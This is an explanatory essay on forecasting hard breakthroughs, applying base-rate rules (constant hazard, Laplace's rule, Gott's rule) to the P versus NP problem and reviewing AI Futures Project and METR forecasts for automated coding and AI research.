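Two complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are for computers, disagreed in late 2026 about how soon their field's most famous question would be settled. The question is whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. After a run of AI results in the field, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog on 25 November that he now felt in his bones that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), Lance Fortnow repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

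Aaronson and Fortnow agree on the definition, since P versus NP is a precise mathematical question, and on the answer, since both believe that P and NP are different. Both also have the relevant knowledge. Mathematicians have proved that several broad families of methods cannot settle the question, and Aaronson helped discover one of these barriers. Fortnow has clearly considered AI too, since he added "or machine".

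They seem to disagree about what AI's success on other problems implies for this one. Fortnow sees no good approach to a proof, and if nobody has a promising start, solving neighbouring problems may bring a proof no closer. Aaronson gives those successes much more weight, with some reason. According to his *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI that proved it in October had invented a completely new construction. If AI can find approaches that specialists never saw, the lack of a known approach is weaker evidence that a proof is far away.

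The two forecasts are still too vague to score. "Not far" has no date, and Fortnow, who is in his sixties, could mean twenty years or more. But Aaronson and Fortnow could find a crux by naming another open problem that faces the same barriers and that nobody knows how to attack, and asking whether AI will solve it by the end of 2028. A solution should make Fortnow less sure that he won't live to see a proof. If AI keeps solving other problems but makes no progress on that one, Aaronson should expect a proof later than he does now.

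## Base rates and how the forecast changes while nothing happens

Aaronson and Fortnow based their forecasts on decades of work in complexity theory. A forecaster who knows nothing about the field can still estimate when somebody will settle P versus NP, using only how long it and other conjectures have stayed open. P versus NP has been open since 1971, when Stephen Cook stated it precisely, and there are records of how long other conjectures took to settle. Those conjectures are the reference class, the past cases the forecaster considers similar enough to supply a base rate. The forecaster also needs a rule for changing the forecast after each year without an answer.

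### The same chance every year

The simplest model gives the event the same hazard rate *h* every year. Divide the next *t* years into *n* short periods, each with a chance of *ht/n* of bringing a proof. As the periods get shorter, the chance that none of them brings one approaches

$$\left(1 - \frac{ht}{n}\right)^n \to e^{-ht}$$

which is the formula behind the curves of experts A and B. If a problem has already been open for *T* years, the chance that it stays open for another *t* is

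$$\frac{e^{-h(T+t)}}{e^{-hT}} = e^{-ht}$$

and *T* has dropped out. In this model, a conjecture that has resisted for a century is exactly as likely to fall next year as one that somebody posed this morning.

In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) estimated *h* from Wikipedia's list of conjectures. They could date 144 of them, 60 solved and 84 still open. They simulated histories of mathematics in which the supply of new conjectures grows by 2% a year, and looked for the hazard rate that best reproduced the real record. The best fit was about 1% a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years. At that rate, P versus NP has about a 10% chance of being resolved in the ten years after 2026.

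Hisano and Sornette thought the evidence too weak for a firm conclusion. The number of mathematicians has grown enormously, so the 1% figure is an average over very different periods. Wikipedia's list probably leaves out many conjectures that took only a few years or decades, because problems tend to become famous by going unsolved for a long time. Hisano and Sornette chose a constant hazard because it was the simplest model, but three other curves fitted the data about as well.

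A second dataset gives a lower rate. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, fitted a curve with a half-life of 117 years, which means an annual hazard rate of 0.6% and a 6% chance of resolution within ten years. This is only a weak independent check, because those conjectures also came from Wikipedia.

In December 2010, *New Scientist* put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at roughly 50%, based on the waiting times of 18 solved problems. Readers objected that leaving out unsolved problems makes waits look too short. The effect can be large. Suppose a hundred conjectures all date from 50 years ago, and each has a 1% chance of being proved in any year it is still open. About 39 will have proofs by now, half of them found in less than 22 years, although the true median wait is 69 years.

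Hisano and Sornette's own estimate was a 41% chance of a solution by 2024, but it seems to contain a different mistake. A hazard rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the whole 53 years from 1971 to 2024. When they wrote, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution, and the same rate gives only 11% for the remaining 12. They said they had also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but the hazard rate would have to average more than 4% a year to give 41% in 12 years.

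### Laplace's rule of succession

Nobody knows the hazard rate for P versus NP, but the long wait is some evidence that it is low. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to use such evidence. He asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. In his rule, each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every chance between 0 and 100% is considered equally likely at the start.

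For a conjecture, a trial is a year and a success is a proof. If the yearly chance is *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Weighting each possible *p* by that probability gives the chance of success in the next year:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

After 55 years of failure the chance is 1/57, or 1.8%. If that year fails too, the next one gets 1/58, and so on. Multiplying the chances of failure over *m* more years leaves a simple fraction, because almost everything cancels:

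$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} \times \frac{n+2}{n+3} \times \cdots \times \frac{n+m}{n+m+1} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

For the next ten years this is 56/66, or 85%, which leaves a 15% chance of an answer.

The rule's weak point is its starting assumption that the first trial has a 50% chance of success. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that someone applying the rule to AI research in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast.

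The answer also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One counts the ten years as a single trial and gives a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten trials and gives 48%. As the unit shrinks towards zero, the answer approaches 50%, and Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit. If *T* is the time observed so far without a success, the chance of no success in a further time *t* is

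$$\frac{1}{1 + t/T}$$

For P versus NP the choice of unit hardly matters any more. The formula gives 15.4%, and counting in years gives 15.2%.

### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula with a different argument. In *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997), he describes visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He assumed that his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's lifetime, so there was a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half of that lifetime. At the start of the middle half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age. Gott therefore gave a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years after his visit.

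More generally, the future lasts at least *Y* times as long as the past whenever the visit falls in the first $1/(1+Y)$ of the lifetime. If every moment is equally likely, the chance of that is

$$P(\text{future} \ge Y \times \text{past}) = \frac{1}{1+Y}$$

Setting *Y* to 10/55 gives a 15% chance of an answer to P versus NP in the next ten years. The median wait always equals the problem's present age, here 55 years, so the median date is 2081. The middle half of the distribution runs from about 2045 to 2191.

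Gott tested the rule on the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on 27 May 1993. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within his 95% ranges. In *Space Longevity*, he reports a 94.55% success rate for the 313 world leaders in power on the same day. These results show good calibration, but the ranges are too wide to be very useful. The 95% range for how much longer something will last runs from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age, so the rule would succeed whether a play that had been open for 100 days closed after three more days or ten more years.

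The physicist Carlton Caves found a flaw in the argument. Someone who knows that a thing exists, but not how old it is, can treat the moment they observe it as random. Once they learn its age, they have to ask how long such things usually last. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) applies Gott's rule to a woman on her fiftieth birthday and gets a one-in-three chance that she will live past 150. Gott says that his formula is most useful where no statistics on lifetimes exist, and that it fails when a wedding guest uses it to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guest is there for its beginning. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) concludes that the rule suits only things with no identifiable time scale.

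A forecaster can also derive the formula without Gott's random visitor, by assuming a constant hazard rate, treating every possible rate as equally likely and then observing *T* years without a breakthrough. This is a more convincing reason to use the formula for a conjecture, although giving every rate the same weight favours high rates and therefore early dates.

### Where the models conflict

| Years after 2026 | Constant 1% hazard | Laplace's rule | Gott's rule |
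|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 50 | 39% | 47% | 48% |
| 100 | 63% | 64% | 65% |
| 300 | 95% | 84% | 85% |

The constant-hazard model is more pessimistic about the next few decades and more optimistic about the distant future. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, a blog post by Lipton and Regan (2019), calculates the age at which the two approaches begin to conflict. Gott's rule gives any problem a 75% chance of lasting at least another third of its present age. An 87-year-old problem would have to last another 29 years, and a 1% annual hazard puts the chance of that at just under 75%. The gap widens for older problems. At a 2% hazard, the conflict begins at age 43, which P versus NP reached in 2014. A century-old problem then has a 36% chance of lasting another 50 years under the constant hazard and a 67% chance under Gott's rule.

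Lipton and Regan conclude that some factor must invalidate at least one of the arguments. One likely factor is that conjectures differ in difficulty. Even if 1% is the right average for new conjectures, those still open after a century are disproportionately the hard ones, so their hazard rate should be lower. The honeycomb conjecture, which says that hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total boundary, goes back at least to 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, it would have had about a one in 700 million chance of staying open that long.

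### Updating on silence

With only two possible hazard rates, it is easy to see how silence changes a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to expert A's 10% and expert B's 1%. After *t* years without a proof, the probability that A is right is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-0.10t}}{e^{-0.10t} + e^{-0.01t}}$$

and the expected hazard rate is the average of the two rates with these weights:

| Years of silence | Probability that A is right | Expected hazard rate | Median further wait |
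|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | 18 years |
| 5 | 39% | 4.5% | 26 years |
| 10 | 29% | 3.6% | 37 years |
| 20 | 14% | 2.3% | 54 years |
| 50 | 1% | 1.1% | 68 years |

Twenty quiet years cut the expected hazard rate from 5.5% to 2.3%, although neither expert ever changes their mind.

One quiet year is weak evidence against A. It has a probability of 90% under A and 99% under B, so it lowers the odds on A by only 9%. The effect of a quiet period also depends on how sure the forecaster was at the start. Davidson gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of AGI at 1% in the first year of research. In his model, a century of failure could reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 110 if the forecaster was very confident in the original estimate, or to 1 in 1,100 if the forecaster thought AGI would be either very easy or very hard. He prefers something close to 1 in 200.

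Each year without a breakthrough should also make it more likely that none will ever come. Laplace's and Gott's rules exclude that possibility, because the probability they give for a breakthrough approaches 100% as the forecast period grows. Suppose that in 1971 a forecaster gave a 10% chance that nobody would ever settle P versus NP, and otherwise assumed a 1% chance of a solution in each year the problem remained open. After 55 years without a solution, the chance of "never" has risen to 16%, and the ten-year forecast has fallen from 9% to 8%.

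A quiet year can also raise the hazard rate, if it mainly means that the work is further along. A woman is more likely to die in any given year of her eighties than of her fifties. Similarly, if a research team is following a plan that should take about five years, a proof becomes more likely each year until the plan is overdue. The hazard rate falls when a quiet year mainly shows that the problem is hard.

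### Always fifty years away

If an open problem has the same chance of being solved every year, the forecast wait never gets shorter, though people often mock forecasts like that. In 2018 the computer scientist William Gasarch asked 124 people, mostly theorists, when somebody would settle P versus NP. His report, *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, gives Fortnow's answer: "It's a Poisson distribution so I'll always say 50 years in the future." In a Poisson process, events arrive at a constant average rate, so Fortnow was describing the constant-hazard model. If 50 years is the median wait, the hazard rate is 1.4% a year, and the median wait stays at 50 years until the problem is solved.

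This is consistent if Fortnow is confident about the rate. If he is unsure, each decade without a breakthrough should lengthen his estimate. Gott's rule would have given a median wait of 47 years in 2018 and gives 55 now, so "50 years" is currently close to both models. By 2071, Gott's rule would give 100 years, while Fortnow's answer would still be 50.

Keeping the *date* fixed is harder to justify. When a year passes without the breakthrough, the forecaster must drop the probability they had put on that year, and all the remaining probability lies later. Without other news, the median date must move later unless they had given that year no chance. Clyde Kruskal, another respondent, kept his answer of 2036 from Gasarch's first poll so that he could "be wrong only once". Keeping that date makes sense as a forecast only if he had also seen some good news.

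By the same reasoning, if respondents had updated just on the fact that no answer had come, the share expecting one before 2100 could only have fallen. It was 62% in the first poll, 53% in the second and 66% in the third. The rise amazed Gasarch because he had seen little or no progress since the second poll. Different people answered each time, which may explain the rise, but at least one respondent in 2018 expected AI to bring the answer sooner.

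Gasarch's own dates for a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, moved later too. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026), he recalls that in 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, in 2016 he expected one by 2026, and in January 2026 he expected one by 2046. Gott's rule would have given median dates of 2010, 2030 and 2050, so he was pushing his forecasts back about as much as the growing wait justified. The proof came within months of his last forecast, although Gott's rule had given it only a 4% chance of arriving in 2026.

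When a predicted date keeps moving back, the forecaster has made an error if they were too confident in the earlier dates. Suppose someone predicts a breakthrough "within twenty years" three times in sixty years and is wrong each time. If they gave each forecast a 50% chance of being right, the chance of three misses was one in eight, which gives little reason to doubt the method. If they gave each a 90% chance, it was one in a thousand, and they should question the method instead of adding another twenty years.

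### Counting effort instead of years

A year is a poor unit for research. Hardly anybody was working on the honeycomb conjecture for most of the two thousand years it was open, so those years tell us little about how hard it was. Sevilla and Erdil's formula works just as well with effort in place of time. If people have put in a total effort of *E* without success, and will put in a further *e*, the chance that the new effort succeeds is

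$$\frac{e}{E + e}$$

When *e* equals *E*, this is one half. So if cumulative effort doubles in the coming period, the rule gives even odds of success in that period, whether it lasts two years or two centuries.

Suppose the number of people working on P versus NP has grown by 2% a year since 1971 and keeps growing at that rate. The next ten years would then add a third to the total effort so far, and the chance of an answer in that decade would be 25% instead of 15%.

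If effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, cumulative effort grows at that rate too, and always takes the same time to double. The median wait is then one doubling time, however long the problem has been open. A reader commenting on the *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* made the similar point that if the number of people interested in the question grows exponentially, the median one lives just one doubling before the end. Fortnow could therefore go on saying "50 years" even if he didn't know how hard the problem was, as long as effort kept doubling every 50 years. Growing effort may also help explain why a constant hazard fitted Hisano and Sornette's data fairly well, since old conjectures are harder on average but more people have been working on them.

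Davidson's report applies these ideas to AGI, which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses a little more information than Laplace's rule but ignores how close current AI seems to be. The forecaster chooses when to start counting, what to count as a trial, how likely the first trial was to succeed, and how strongly to hold on to that first estimate. If the first trial had a chance of 1 in *N*, then with Davidson's preferred setting for the last of these choices, the chance of success within the next *m* trials after *n* failures is

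$$\frac{m}{N + n + m - 1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Counting years from 1956, it gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036. Davidson's central choice of *N* = 300 reduced this to 4%. For P versus NP, Laplace's rule gives a 15% chance of a solution in the next ten years, but the forecast falls to 6% if the chance in the first year was 1 in 100.

Davidson then tried counting in other units. When he counted each 1% increase in the total years that researchers had spent on AI, his estimate was 8%. When he counted each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far, it was 15%, partly because he put half the weight on starting the count much later. Using percentages means that going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000, which suits a forecaster who doesn't know even roughly how much effort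 the breakthrough needs. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

### How much work does an AI researcher do?

AI makes effort much harder to count. Suppose people have spent 10,000 researcher-years on a conjecture, and AI systems are about to spend 50,000 years' worth of work on it. The forecast depends almost entirely on the exchange rate between the two:

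| Value of one AI researcher-year in human researcher-years | Effort added | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 83% |
| 1/10 | 5,000 | 33% |
| 1/100 | 500 | 5% |

Fortnow would choose a value near zero for P versus NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, he compares setting language models on the problem to having many cavemen cooperate to reach the moon, because too much has to happen first. A reader, Patrick, replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months. He argued that anyone confident that AI will fail would have to be equally confident that humans would fail in hundreds of years. His example was the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres. Ruling out every possible arrangement must once have looked hopeless, but mathematicians did it with techniques that hadn't existed when Kepler posed the problem.

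Patrick's argument is good if the AI's work really is equivalent to three hundred years of ordinary research, which would give P versus NP an 85% chance of being solved under Gott's rule and 95% with a constant 1% hazard. But a thousand copies of one model that all try the same approach are closer to one attempt than to a thousand. Some steps also have to follow others, since even a large team can't use a technique before somebody invents it. One objection to Fortnow is that cavemen who could build on one another's results very quickly might soon advance beyond the caveman stage.

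AI's failure to solve a problem is hard to interpret for the same reason. Gasarch asks whether ten years of such failure would show that known techniques can't solve the problem. He thinks probably not, partly because AI companies may stop working on mathematics. News outlets put the cost of OpenAI's effort at around $15 million, and mathematicians with open problems are not a big market. If the companies stopped, a forecaster who counted calendar years instead of effort would keep lowering the hazard rate even though nobody had learned anything.

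### Choosing the cases and the starting date

Every base rate depends on the choice of reference class. Davidson considered four classes when estimating the first-trial probability of AGI. His estimates from one of them, ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, ranged from 1 in 300 to 1 in 50 a year. Another, notable mathematical conjectures, gave about 1 in 170. The conjectures had the best data, but he thought they were the least relevant to AGI. They are a much better match for P versus NP, but for most of them, unlike P versus NP, nobody has proved that whole families of methods cannot work. A class limited to problems with such proofs would be more relevant but too small to give a reliable rate.

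The starting date matters too. Lipton and Regan note that Kurt Gödel described the P versus NP problem in a letter to John von Neumann in 1956. If we count from that letter, Gott's rule gives 12.5% for the next ten years instead of 15%. The range of possible starting dates is much wider for AGI. If we count attempts to automate work from 5000 BC, almost seven thousand years of failure bring Davidson's estimate for 2036 down to about 0.2%. If he gives ancient years less weight because technology changed so slowly then, the years before 1956 count as only about 140 to 220 trials, and the estimate is around 3%.

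Another problem with Gott's rule is that people seldom hear about a conjecture at a random moment. Regan learned of P versus NP in 1979, eight years after Cook's paper. The rule would have made him 75% confident of a solution by 2003. Lipton learned of it within months of the paper, so the rule failed even more badly for him. Someone who asks about the problem in December 2026 because AI has just proved the Riemann hypothesis hasn't chosen a random moment either.

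The hardest objection to answer is that the rate can change. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), Gasarch describes several conjectures that he had expected to stay open for his lifetime but that AI resolved in autumn 2026. These results suggest that the old 1% may be out of date. A forecaster could respond by restarting the count of years without an answer, but a count that begins in January 2025 covers only two years. Gott's rule then gives an 83% chance of an answer to P versus NP within ten years, while Davidson's formula, with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, gives 9%. After so short a wait, the forecast depends almost entirely on the forecaster's starting assumption.

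Keeping both possibilities in the forecast is safer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the hazard rate for P versus NP has jumped to 10% a year, and a 70% chance that it is still 1%. The chance of a solution within ten years is then 26%. Three years without a solution would lower the probability of a jump only to 25%, and ten years would lower it only to 15%.

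## Breaking the breakthrough into prerequisites and early signs

A base rate treats a breakthrough as a single event and doesn't account for how much of the work is already done. Someone who knows the subject can instead list the steps that have to happen first, estimate each one and combine the estimates. Forecasters can also watch for these steps before the breakthrough arrives.

### Prerequisites and routes

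Suppose a household robot needs dexterous hands, a way to learn its way around a new home, and reliable planning. A forecaster gives each a 60% chance of existing by 2035. The chance that all three exist is

$$P(A \cap B \cap C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B)$$

If the three are independent, the chance of all three succeeding is 0.6³, or 22%. If they are perfectly correlated, perhaps because the same investment would produce all of them or none, it is 60%. The chance is usually somewhere in between. If success with hands raises the chance for learning to 75%, and success with both raises the chance for planning to 85%, the chance of all three is 38%. So the forecaster should estimate the chance of each part assuming the earlier ones have succeeded.

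Alternative routes raise the probability, because any one of them is enough. For *n* independent routes the chance is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. Adding the two chances would give 60%, which double-counts the 9% chance that both succeed. If the routes are perfectly correlated, the chance stays at 30%.

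The way the parts fit together can change a date enormously. Take three independent parts, each with a hazard rate of 10% a year and therefore a median wait of 7 years on its own:

| How the parts fit together | Median wait for the breakthrough |
|---|---|
| Any one of them is enough | 2.3 years |
| All three are necessary, and people work on them at the same time | 16 years |
| All three are necessary, and each can start only after the one before | 27 years |

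### Too many steps, too few routes

Forecasters who break an event into parts tend to list too many steps as necessary. Often a listed step is only the way people currently expect to solve the problem. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all happening, so a long enough list can make almost anything look unlikely.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considered two such steps in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Each would remove a limit of current AI systems, which don't keep learning after training as people do and need far more data than people. He found both limits plausible but doubted that they had to be removed before AI could automate AI research. Larger versions of existing systems might automate it despite the limits, and could then help to remove them. A forecaster who treats removing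 both limits as necessary, and gives each an independent 50% chance of being removed by 2030, can't put automated research above 25% by then, however good the systems get at everything else.

Forecasters also overlook routes that nobody has imagined, but they can still assign them a probability. Adding a 20% chance of success by some unlisted route to the two 30% routes raises the total from 51% to 61%. Forecasters can roughly estimate that chance by counting how many of the field's past breakthroughs came by a route that was on nobody's list ten years earlier.

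Both errors make the forecast too late. Leaving out a necessary step makes it too early. For that reason, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date about a year and a half later than their model's, mostly to allow for mistakes and for data shortages that the model ignored.

### Relevance trees, readiness levels and maps

Planners have developed several tools for laying out the parts, and most of them produce something other than a date.

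A relevance tree divides a goal into tasks, and each task into unsolved problems. The American company Honeywell used one in the 1960s for military and space planning. At each fork, experts divide 100% among the branches according to their importance, then multiply the shares along each path. For a household robot, if planning gets 30% and recovering from mistakes gets 40% of planning's share, recovering from mistakes gets 12% overall. The resulting ranking of problems helps people decide what to fund.

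Technology readiness levels, which NASA began developing in the 1970s, rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 3, an experiment has shown that the critical function works; at level 6, a prototype has worked in realistic conditions; and at level 9, the technology has worked in actual use. A system is usually only as ready as its least ready component. The levels suit a new rocket engine better than a research breakthrough, because a technology reaches level 1 only after somebody has found the principle. They also don't measure how long it will take to reach the next level.

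In scenario mapping, a group draws possible events as boxes and connects them with arrows to show several routes to the breakthrough. Events on many routes are the ones worth watching. The map has no probabilities unless someone adds them, as forecasters do in a conditional tree.

### Precursors of the nuclear chain reaction

Joseph Martino, whose textbook *Technological Forecasting for Decision Making* first appeared in 1972, thought that a forecaster could often see a breakthrough coming by monitoring precursor events. The forecaster collects reports of new results, screens out the irrelevant ones, works out what the rest would imply together, and decides in advance how much evidence should trigger a warning. The first nuclear chain reaction shows what this can achieve:

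| Date | Event | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| February 1932 | James Chadwick reports the neutron, which can enter an atomic nucleus without being repelled | A reaction that neutrons set off and that releases more neutrons |
| September 1933 | Leo Szilard thinks of the chain reaction | An element in which it would work |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find barium in uranium that they have bombarded with neutrons, which Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explain as the splitting of the nucleus | Evidence that the split releases spare neutrons |
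| Spring 1939 | Teams in Paris and New York detect spare neutrons | Enough pure material, arranged so that few neutrons escape |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team runs the first reactor, in Chicago | |

In 1933 Szilard correctly identified the prerequisites for a nuclear chain reaction, but he looked for the reaction in the wrong elements, such as beryllium and indium, and his experiments failed. On 21 December 1938, the day before Hahn and Strassmann submitted their evidence of nuclear fission, he suggested that the British Admiralty withdraw his chain-reaction patent, which it was keeping secret.

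Somebody monitoring physics in the 1930s could not have given a useful date before that winter. Afterwards the remaining problems were mostly engineering, and the monitor would have had more than three years' warning. But the list looks much cleaner in hindsight than it would have at the time, when the monitor would also have collected dozens of promising results that led nowhere.

### A time horizon for the automated coder

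The AI Futures Project has tried to build the indicator that AI research lacks. Its model divides the automation of AI research into writing code and "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). It defines an automated coder as an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, and a superhuman AI researcher as one that also matches the best human's research taste and makes all the human researchers unnecessary.

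In the December 2025 version, the group extended METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, until it reached a value that seemed high enough for an automated coder. It then adjusted for changes in computing power and staff, and for AI's own contribution to research. Nobody knew what the value should be. Kokotajlo asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would do or whether it would take 100 years. A rough extrapolation shows how much that matters, starting from METR's figure of 3.1 hours in May 2026 and doubling every four months:

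| 80% horizon required | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | December 2029 |
| 100 years (200,000 hours) | 16.0 | September 2031 |

A threshold 1,200 times higher delays the date by less than three and a half years, which is surprisingly little. The shape of the curve matters more. The group expected each doubling to come faster than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at *d* = 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite after

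$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = \frac{d}{1 - 0.9} = 40 \text{ months}$$

and reaches one year in June 2028. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the one-year horizon comes in February 2031.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model on these grounds. The single setting that controls whether doublings speed up could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and a few years of data hardly constrain it. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33 and drops time horizon altogether. It treats the tasks that AI can't yet do as the bottleneck. If AI automates a share *f* of the work and does its part almost instantly, research labour speeds up by

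$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

so automating half the tasks only doubles the speed, while automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. It also rests on educated guesses, though, and METR doubts that anyone can test it on earlier years, when there was hardly any automation to measure.

### Coding speedup and revenue

By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). New models had kept up the fast growth in time horizon, and METR had revised its measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The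 lower threshold is a judgment, and it makes the date in the rough extrapolation above about six months earlier.

In August the group added two other ways to locate the automated coder. One is coding speedup, or how many times faster programmers work with AI. If *u* is the speedup today, *U* the speedup that an automated coder would provide, and *d* the time in which the excess over 1 doubles, the wait is

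$$t = d \log_2 \frac{U - 1}{u - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speedup of 2 today, 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 21 months, or May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows where the uncertainty lies:

| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Automated coder needs a speedup of 32, the full model's median value | September 2028 |
| Speedup today is 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
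| Speedup today is 1.04, the low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |

The threshold matters much less than it did for time horizon, but the forecaster now has to know the present speedup, for which the evidence is poor. METR thought its own study understated the speedup, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The staff surveys probably overstate it. The doubling time comes partly from a rise in reported speedup from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the AI Futures Project notes that the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey.

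The other addition is revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

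All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. They deserve less credit than three independent witnesses would, because the same person chose the settings for each and all three depend on the same recent run of fast progress. The group admitted that it might have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. The resulting forecasts, published by Lifland and colleagues, still differed greatly:

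| Forecaster | 10% chance of an automated coder | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group hadn't stated that condition consistently before, so its earlier dates are only roughly comparable.

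### Checking a scenario against events

The group also watches for early signs. In December 2025 Kokotajlo listed evidence that would change his mind. He would expect the breakthrough sooner if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled. He would also look for a reliable trend in coding speedup. He thought benchmark progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two.

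*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed list of precursors. In its scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

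*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario was published in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before the end of that year. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months would become 32 (21/0.65), ending at the end of 2027, and the 33 months would become 51, ending in mid-2029. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace nearer 75%. Adjusting dates in this way is a sensible use of early signs, but it assumes that the later steps will lag as much as the earlier ones. That assumption would fail if the scenario had left out a step that takes ten years, which is possible even if its predictions about benchmarks and revenue are right.

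### The November revision

METR spent 11 weeks in autumn 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

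Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). In August, the chance of that speedup by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at almost every mental task before 2028.

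They checked the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model many times and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

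The last method needs care, because it relies on the few runs in which something very unlikely happened. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, or the observation may be. Suppose METR's methods would produce a result like this 80% of the time if the speedup were real, and 20% of the time if it were much smaller. Starting from 4%, the probability that it is real would then be

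$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.8}{0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.2} \approx 14\%$$

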